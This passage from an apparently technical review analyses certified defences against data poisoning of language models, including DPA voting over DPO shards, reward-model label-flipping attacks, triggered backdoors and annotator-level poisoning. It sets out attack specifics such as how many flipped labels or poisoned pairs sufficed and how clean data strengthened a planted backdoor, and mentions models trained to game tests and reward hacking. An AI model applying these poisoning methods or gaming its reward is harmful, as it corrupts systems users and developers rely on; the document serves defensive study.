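The second set of experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the one people preferred more probable. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers into 20 shards and fine-tuned three models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the share of prompts for which the first token of the model's answer is certain to stay the same after a given number of insertions into or deletions from the training data. The number in brackets is the average number of tokens at the start of the answer that are certain to stay the same.

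| Model | Method | 1 change | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | DPA | 94.6% (6.14) | 83.2% (2.82) | 70.2% (1.44) | 58.5% (0.74) | 45.5% (0.50) |
| OLMo-1B | DPA with run-off | 100% (8.09) | 99.6% (6.55) | 96.3% (3.65) | 85.5% (1.89) | 62.0% (0.80) |
| OLMo-1B | DPA, collective | 95.1% (7.28) | 84.4% (3.89) | 71.6% (1.83) | 58.6% (0.77) | 46.3% (0.51) |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA | 86.3% (5.75) | 66.2% (2.55) | 45.2% (1.26) | 26.8% (0.59) | 9.6% (0.25) |
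| Gemma2-2B | DPA with run-off | 100% (8.31) | 98.9% (5.92) | 90.6% (3.18) | 72.5% (1.74) | 42.4% (0.78) |
| Gemma2-2B | DPA, collective | 88.4% (6.95) | 72.9% (3.42) | 54.4% (1.64) | 31.6% (0.67) | 9.4% (0.25) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA | 91.8% (6.30) | 79.7% (3.46) | 67.4% (2.08) | 50.2% (1.22) | 22.5% (0.45) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA with run-off | 100% (7.96) | 99.2% (7.67) | 94.8% (4.52) | 80.1% (2.68) | 53.9% (1.30) |
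| Qwen1.5-4B | DPA, collective | 93.0% (7.49) | 81.4% (4.35) | 70.0% (2.45) | 51.4% (1.30) | 22.1% (0.44) |

Even against a single change, an ordinary vote guarantees only about six tokens, less than a typical sentence. According to the paper's appendix, each model wrote its full answer once in these tests, and the votes came from the stored answers. Once two answers differ by a word, their later tokens no longer line up, which may partly explain why the guaranteed openings are so short.

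At nine changes, three of the collective figures (two for Qwen and one for Gemma) are slightly lower than those for plain DPA. This cannot happen if both use the same votes, because a collective certificate only restricts the attacker further. The collective percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 700 or 800 and the plain ones do not, so the two probably come from different sets of prompts. Small gains for the collective method could therefore also be due to the difference in prompts.

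The run-off figures are surprisingly high. On image datasets, a run-off added at most 4.7 percentage points to DPA, but it added 46 for Gemma at seven changes. In a normal run-off with 20 models, a first token can withstand nine changes only if no rival has more than one first-round vote. A rival with two votes would keep both in the second round and win after nine changes. Nearly all tokens that meet this condition would also withstand seven changes in an ordinary vote. Yet for Gemma, the run-off certified 42.4% of first tokens at nine changes, while the ordinary vote certified only 26.8% at seven.

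Random sampling could explain this. If each model samples its first-round vote but compares scores in the second round, it may vote for a rival by chance and then for the winner. Ghitu and Wicker do not say whether their run-off works this way.

The paper also concludes that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. But the tool experiment had 25 times as many shards and much simpler outputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

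The harmful targets for validity were the dataset's helpful but unsafe answers. The table gives the share of prompts for which an attacker cannot induce the first harmful token. The figure in brackets is the average number of consecutive harmful tokens, counting from the first, that the certificate rules out.

| Model | Method | 1 change | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | TPA | 100% (20.8) | 100% (19.7) | 99.1% (19.3) | 82.6% (14.7) | 54.8% (9.2) |
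| OLMo-1B | TPA, collective | 100% (26.1) | 100% (25.6) | 100% (25.0) | 100% (24.2) | 99.0% (22.9) |
| Gemma2-2B | TPA | 100% (20.5) | 100% (19.1) | 98.5% (18.5) | 65.6% (13.1) | 26.2% (8.2) |
| Gemma2-2B | TPA, collective | 100% (25.6) | 100% (24.9) | 100% (24.3) | 99.8% (23.2) | 95.5% (21.5) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | TPA | 100% (25.4) | 99.0% (23.9) | 95.6% (21.8) | 72.6% (14.7) | 38.6% (8.6) |
| Qwen1.5-4B | TPA, collective | 100% (26.6) | 100% (25.9) | 100% (24.9) | 99.2% (23.6) | 92.6% (21.2) |

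The TPA figures are much higher than those for stability, as expected, since blocking one particular token is easier than preventing every change.

The collective figures at nine changes look too good. Suppose 14 of the 20 models vote for one harmless token and none for the harmful one, which is about the largest lead that seven changes can overcome. If an attacker picks nine models at random and makes them all vote for the harmful token, that token wins outright about 78% of the time. TPA leaves 34% of Gemma's prompts open to an attack with seven changes, so even a random set of nine models should succeed on about a quarter of all prompts at once, but the collective certificate puts the maximum at 4.5%. The figures for the other two models conflict in the same way, so these certificates need checking before anyone relies on them.

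### What sampling does to the guarantee

In the preference experiments, the models sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.25 for stability and 0.15 for validity. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, and at zero it always picks the most probable. Because sampling is random, two runs on the same clean data can produce different answers, which makes it unclear which answer the certificate protects.

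Defenders can still sample if they fix every random number in advance, for example by calculating it from the prompt, the shard number and the token's position. Each vote then depends only on the shard, as DPA's proof requires. Ghitu and Wicker do not mention fixing these numbers, and they do not give the rule that assigns examples to shards.

Fixed seeds and a temperature of zero may not make outputs repeatable either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that a small number of token positions still differed between runs across thousands of completions from OpenAI's interface with fixed seeds. The usual cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the remedy is software that gives the same result for a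 request whatever else is in the batch. Without such software, a defender could subtract a margin from the certified radius. For example, if rounding changes at most two votes between runs, a certificate for nine changes still covers seven.

### An attack far beyond the certified radius

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a real attack, in which they rewrote the preferred answers in 10% of the preference data so that the model would mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" At a temperature of 0.8, the attack raised OLMo's rate of mentioning Tesla by 49 percentage points in a single model and by 6 in the ensemble. The ensemble was less affected than the single model in all 24 comparisons.

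No certificate covers this attack, because with 20 shards, ten well-placed examples can reach half of the models, and poisoning 10% of the data affects every shard. Each base model was trained on the same share of poison as the single model, but on only a twentieth as many poisoned examples and for 250 steps instead of 5,000.

Voting also suppresses words that each model uses only sometimes. If every model mentions Tesla in 40% of its answers but at different points, "Tesla" will rarely win a vote. The lower success rate may therefore come partly from voting and short training, and attacks designed for an ensemble might do better.

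### Clean data can strengthen poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data made the poison effective. When an attack exceeds the certified radius, having many clean examples and only a few poisoned ones may therefore not limit the harm.

Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

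A similar pattern appeared when the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the tests it was given, each with a prompt that asked for this. Under that prompt, a model fine-tuned on 970 examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when all the examples were poisoned, and to 15.7% when only 20% were.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone do not tell the model whether German goes with Michael or with lists of numbers. The clean lists rule out the second possibility. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

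1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + C))

where P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones of the same kind. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values they use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the strength is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones added.

Splitting the data at random has the opposite effect, because it reduces the number of both poisoned and clean lists in each shard. With 20 shards, each would contain about 250 poisoned and 5,000 clean lists, and the formula gives a strength of 0.14. This agrees with the finding that, even with 100,000 clean examples, the larger of the two models tested needed about 500 poisoned ones. Nobody has tested the effect on an ensemble. Clarke and colleagues used only small language models and poison they had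 made themselves.

DPA's certificate is unaffected, because it treats a model as compromised once its shard contains any poisoned data. But a defender who tests a supplier's dataset by training on it alone could miss a backdoor that appears only when other data are added.

### When a whole source is bad

A supplier can poison everything it delivers, which exceeds any realistic limit on the number of bad examples. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains one model per data source. The models jointly write new answers to all the training prompts. Under one of the paper's rules for combining their predictions, a token's probability rises above its pretrained value only if every model raises it, and only by the smallest of their increases. A fresh copy of the pretrained model then trains on the new answers, so users have to run only one model.

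In one test, all four models learned to recognise what a user was asking for, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The final model gave bad advice in at most 5% of its medical answers. It recognised requests with about 87% accuracy, which matched the models trained on single sources. A majority vote among the four models would have produced bad advice when three of them had learned to give it.

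Requiring all the models to agree also lets one source block a useful behaviour. In one experiment, four sources were meant to teach a model to end its answers with a joke. When the jokes were left out of one source, none of 128 answers ended with a joke, down from nearly all. Requiring only three of the four models to agree restored most of the jokes.

The method has no certificate. A bad example directly affects only one source model, but its prompt also enters the training set of the single final model. Narang and colleagues warn that an attacker who poses as several suppliers could create false agreement.

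### The shared pretrained model

All of these methods start every copy from the same pretrained model. OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, the starting point in the tool experiment, was trained on a large collection of text and a set of instructions, and the certificates cover neither. A backdoor planted in either could affect all 500 votes. The models might then all vote for the attacker's answer, and its certificate would have the largest possible radius.

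## Reward models trained on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use human comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. An attacker who corrupts the comparisons can change the scores, and through them the language model.

### From comparisons to scores

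An annotator reads a prompt with two answers, x and y, and marks the better one. If the reward model gives them the scores R(x) and R(y), the Bradley-Terry formula converts the scores into the probability that a person prefers y:

e^R(y) / (e^R(x) + e^R(y))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% probability. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

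A reward model's preference probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to every answer's score leaves these probabilities the same, so two reward models can match on every comparison and still assign very different scores.

In the second stage, the language model (now called the policy) writes answers and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable by maximising the average score minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the original model's. A simpler method, best-of-N, samples N answers to each prompt and trains the policy on the highest-scoring one.

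### Attacks on the comparisons

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can flip labels but cannot change the prompts or answers. A promotion attack tries to make the reward model score a chosen answer above as many others as possible, and a demotion attack tries to make it score a chosen answer below as many as possible. To make the test hard, they promoted the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest.

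The language-model experiment used a reward model based on LLaMA-7B, trained on 30,000 comparisons labelled by which answer was less harmful. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100% for both goals. To promote an answer, the attacker simply finds the pairs whose losing answer is most similar to it and flips their labels. This worked so well because the dataset contains many nearly identical answers, so a few flips can reverse most of the evidence about the target. The result comes from a single run because training was expensive.

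The attack also affected the trained policy, which chose the target answer 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped, compared with less than 1% of the time without an attack. Other tasks required flipping more labels. On comparisons of Amazon product reviews, the attack succeeded completely with 5% flipped. In three simulated robot tasks, flipping 10% of the labels gave a promotion success rate of about 90% in one and just over 50% in the other two.

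Wu and colleagues tested four defences:

- Spectral filtering removes examples whose internal representations are unusual.
- Meta-Sift also tries to identify poisoned examples and remove them before training.
- The loss filter trains a model, drops the pairs it fits worst and trains again.
- ALIBI randomises the labels, using differential privacy, and then corrects for the noise statistically.

The study left Meta-Sift out of the language-model test because it needed too much repeated training, and the other three defences had no significant effect in that test. ALIBI did best in the other tests. With 10% of the Amazon data poisoned, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60%, and that of demotion attacks to about 40%. The study did not test a vote among models trained on separate shards of the data.

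Other attackers insert new comparisons. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) did this to try to make a policy mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. It added 2,000 pairs to a dataset of 44,000 and 3,500 pairs to one of 349,000. A reward model trained on the smaller dataset preferred the attacker's answers to the ones people had chosen in 22% of cases without the poison and 88% with it. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 72%, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

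The RLHFPoison attack, from *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, flipped selected preference labels so that the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The policy trained with that reward model then generated longer answers.

DPO can be easier to poison than PPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, planted a backdoor in models with 7 billion parameters by poisoning 0.5% of 42,537 pairs, whereas earlier attacks on PPO had needed about 4%. They chose the pairs where a model trained on clean data most strongly favoured the preferred answer, then added a trigger to the prompts and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers at 3.4 after five passes through the data, compared with 2.3 when the attackers chose the pairs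 at random. Attacks without a trigger required poisoning far more pairs.

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to find the preference pairs that contribute most to safe behaviour. Flipping the labels on a small share of these pairs substantially lowered the safety scores of new reward models and hardly affected their chat scores. These models had 1 and 3 billion parameters, fewer than Wu and colleagues' model, so the result does not replicate theirs at a larger scale. But Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed no more documents in larger models, which is a reason not to rely on size for protection.

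### Certifying one comparison

Suppose a defender splits 330,000 comparisons into 500 shards of about 660, using a hash function that ignores the labels, and trains a reward model on each shard. For a new pair of answers, each reward model votes for the answer it scores higher. If the vote is 400 to 100, DPA's formula guarantees that flipping any 149 labels cannot change the result.

The published attacks would require very small shards. The table shows how many shards a certificate would need even if every reward model agreed:

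| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Shards needed | Pairs per shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, flipped labels | 90 | 181 | 166 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, trigger and flipped labels | 212 | 849 | 50 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, insertions, smaller dataset | 2,000 | 4,001 | 11 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, insertions, larger dataset | 3,500 | 7,001 | 50 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues' pairs count twice because adding a trigger to the prompt can move a pair to another shard.

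A vote also does not directly produce the scores used in policy training. Suppose three reward models rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. By two votes to one, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no set of scores fits the votes. The defender can instead take the median of the reward models' scores, which is subject to the limits described for numerical outputs, based on positions in the sorted list. Each model's zero point is arbitrary, so before taking the median, the defender should subtract each model's score for a fixed reference answer to the same prompt from that model's other scores.

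### One annotator can reach every shard

These certificates are stated in terms of the number of poisoned comparisons, but an attacker is more likely to control annotators. Wu and colleagues note that a widely used safety dataset contains about 330,000 pairs from only 70 annotators, or about 4,700 each on average. If the defender assigns pairs to 500 shards by hashing their content, an average annotator has about nine pairs in each shard, and the probability that any shard contains none of that annotator's pairs is only about 4%. The vote then has no certificate against a single dishonest annotator.

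The defender can instead put all of an annotator's comparisons in the same shard. This allows at most 70 shards, one per annotator. With 70 shards, a unanimous vote withstands 34 dishonest annotators, or 35 if the winner also wins ties. A vote of 56 to 14 withstands 20. However, each reward model is then trained on one person's preferences, so honest disagreement between annotators narrows the vote margins more than it would with randomly mixed shards.

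Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators who each label a small part of the data, which would also improve the certificate. With 3,300 annotators labelling 100 pairs each, the defender could assign all of an annotator's pairs to the same one of 500 shards. A unanimous vote would then withstand 249 dishonest annotators, who could supply 24,900 false labels, or 7.5% of the dataset. If the defender assigned the pairs individually, a unanimous vote would withstand only 249 false labels.

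This certificate is measured in accounts rather than people, and one attacker may have many accounts. Wu and colleagues point out that annotators are often anonymous and recruited online. A larger and more open workforce reduces each person's influence but makes it easier to register false accounts, so the guarantee depends on checking identities.

### Noisy labels narrow the margin

People disagree about which answer is better even when the data hasn't been poisoned. The clean reward models in *Best-of-Venom* were trained on full datasets but matched the human choice on only about 72% of unseen comparisons. A model trained on a shard of 660 pairs would probably do worse.

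Disagreement between the models also shrinks the radius. With 500 shards, a unanimous vote withstands 249 flips, while a 60% majority withstands 49 and a 55% majority 24. Margins may be wider on safety questions, where the better response is often clearer. Shi and colleagues' clean reward models scored 92% and 95% on the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, though each was trained on about 102,000 pairs.

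### The policy searches for high scores

A certificate covers a particular pair of answers, whereas policy training searches a vast number of possible answers for the highest-scoring ones. Some score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Even if 99% of answers had certified scores, training could still steer the policy towards the other 1%.

Baumgärtner and colleagues observed that training amplifies poison. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt, trained the policy on the highest-scoring one and repeated this three times. In most of their experiments, one round was enough to double how often the policy wrote what the attacker wanted, and further rounds usually raised the rate again.

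A certificate can cover best-of-N if the developer uses best-of-N only to choose answers for users, not to train the policy. Suppose a clean model writes 32 candidates using fixed random seeds. The defender calculates how many label flips it would take for each of the other 31 to overtake the winner, and the smallest number sets the radius. Once the developer trains on the winners, one changed choice can alter the policy's behaviour on every prompt. To guarantee that the policy stays the same, the defender would have to certify the choice for every training prompt. With 44,000 prompts, some votes will be almost tied, so the radius for the whole policy is likely to be zero.

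Poison can also bypass the reward model, because developers often fine-tune the policy on the preferred answers before reinforcement learning. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this, and found that using separate data for the policy and the reward model made the attack less effective.

### When the attacker can watch the model learn

Developers often collect preferences in rounds, asking people to compare answers from the latest version of the policy. A false label in the first round can change the policy, which then generates different answers for the second round. Every annotator may then see different pairs, so one false label can indirectly change the data in all the shards instead of just one. A certificate for the second round alone does not cover this effect, because it is calculated with those pairs already fixed.

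The attacker can also adapt to what the model has learned so far. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved that carefully designed preferences can mislead RLHF algorithms that learn while collecting feedback.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) derives a certificate against an attacker who sees the model's current weights before choosing each bad example. The model updates after every example, and each example is poisoned with a fixed probability.

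Their proof assigns a number, λ, to every possible set of weights. For each set of weights and each bad example the attacker could choose, they add the attacker's current gain to the expected change in λ at the next update. Over a long run, the changes in λ cancel out on average, because their total is just the difference between its last and first values. The attacker's average gain therefore cannot exceed the largest of these sums. Any λ gives a valid bound, but finding one that gives a small bound is difficult.

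Bose and colleagues applied this to a simple reward model for HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score answers for qualities such as helpfulness. BERT turned each answer into a list of features, and the reward model was a weighted sum of them. There is only one model, so poisoned examples affect it directly, but a penalty on large weights shrinks the weights slightly at every update, so the effect of earlier poisoned examples fades. Both the certificates and actual attacks showed that poor choices of the penalty and learning rate left the model vulnerable.

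This certificate bounds the reward model's average error over a long run. It does not guarantee the outcome of any single comparison. Bose and colleagues did not train a policy, and they leave deep networks to future work.

### Ensembles without a certificate

Researchers also combine reward models without certifying robustness to poisoning. Haider and colleagues proposed COBRA in 2025, which uses a consensus among several reward models to reduce the effect of malicious feedback. Consensus helps when the false labels affect only a minority of the models. If a dishonest annotator contributes to the training data of every model, the consensus score may be wrong.

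More often, researchers use ensembles to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members make some of the same mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In a vote over shards, all the reward models usually start from the same pretrained model, so they can share its errors.

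The way an ensemble combines scores also determines which attacks it resists. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) mixes an ordinary reward with the lowest reward from a set of estimates. If an ensemble uses only the lowest score, an attacker has to corrupt every model that scores an answer low to promote it, but only one model to demote it. If the ensemble uses the median, the attacker has to corrupt about half of the models to do either.

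Some methods use the models to select or weight the data. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models check each other's training examples, which improved the RewardBench score by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were noisy. However, each model influences what the other learns, so one bad example can affect both. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) instead fits a single reward model and treats corrupted labels as rare outliers.

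Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues estimate how far to trust each annotator while training the reward model, including those who consistently give wrong answers. An attacker who lies selectively is harder to identify. In the dataset with 70 annotators, two people could flip 0.3% of all labels by lying about one in ten of their pairs, which could easily pass for ordinary disagreement.

Collecting several labels for each pair is a more direct protection, which Wu and colleagues also recommend. If four of 70 annotators are dishonest and each pair gets one label, they control 5.7% of the labels. If five randomly assigned annotators label each pair and the majority decides, the dishonest annotators hold a majority on only about 0.07% of pairs, though they can still change the result where honest annotators disagree. With five labels per pair, however, 330,000 labels cover only 66,000 pairs.

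The extra labels have to come from different people. For one of its reward models, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes prompting the language model DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and averaging the results. This reduces random errors and any preference for the answer shown first. But if poisoned data had biased DeepSeek-V3, all four judgments could be wrong in the same way.

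An ensemble can be worth using even where it offers no certificate. When the labels are spread over more people and more models, an attacker has to corrupt more of them. Ghitu and Wicker's vote over DPO models also weakened an attack that far exceeded the vote's certified radius.

### Guarantees that reach the policy

No published certificate appears to cover the individual outputs of a neural policy trained with a neural reward model. Two lines of work prove weaker guarantees about the trained policy.

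*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, 2025) covers both stages of RLHF. The method first finds a set of reward functions that could be correct given the corrupted data, then looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. The guarantee applies to the policy's overall performance, not particular answers, and depends on how well the data cover the behaviour the policy might choose.

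*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) bounds how far flipped labels can move a policy trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model. The policies are log-linear, meaning that an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) had shown that, for such policies, flipping a given label always shifts the training gradient by the same vector, whose length depends on how much the features of the two answers differ.

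The defender can therefore rank the pairs by how much damage a flip could do, drop the top K and train on the rest. Unlike trimming by loss, this method selects pairs without using their labels, so an attacker who only flips labels cannot influence which pairs the defender drops. The bound holds if the attacker has flipped at most K labels and the policy's weights stay within a limited region during training.

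In an experiment with 160,000 pairs, an attacker flipped the 30% of labels with the largest possible effect. The KL divergence from the clean policy fell from 0.155 to 0.018 when those pairs were dropped. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, with the same penalty on large changes to the weights, dropping pairs reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118.

The proven bound is far looser than these measurements. It divides the possible shift in the gradient by the curvature of the training objective, which is small when there are many features. Suppose there are 384 features, as in the experiment, β is 1 and the feature differences all have length one. Even with the most favourable curvature, the closed-form bound for 0.3% flipped labels allows a KL divergence of about 95. It guarantees a divergence below 0.155 only if no more than about 19 of the 160,000 pairs have flipped labels.

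Averaging clipped scores from several reward models gives a simpler bound. Suppose 70 reward models are each trained on a different annotator's labels, their scores are clipped to between 0 and 1, and the policy trains on the average. One dishonest annotator can then change the average score by at most 1/70 for all possible answers at once, including those the policy discovers during training.

The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer its original probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If no score changes by more than c, no answer's probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2c/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is 1.33 for one dishonest annotator, 3.1 for four and about 17 for ten. If an answer would have a probability of one in a million after clean training, four dishonest annotators could raise it to at most about three in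 a million. The calculation assumes that the original model is clean and that training finds the exact optimum. PPO only approximates that optimum, and a small change in the scores could change how real training proceeds.

The defender could avoid that assumption by training a separate reward model and policy on each shard and having the policies vote on every token. DPA's proof applies to any repeatable training procedure, so it would cover both stages, just as Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover DPO. The defender would have to run a full round of reinforcement learning for every shard, and then run every policy on every prompt. Each reward model would also be trained on only a small part of the data, so it would probably have more errors for its policy to exploit.
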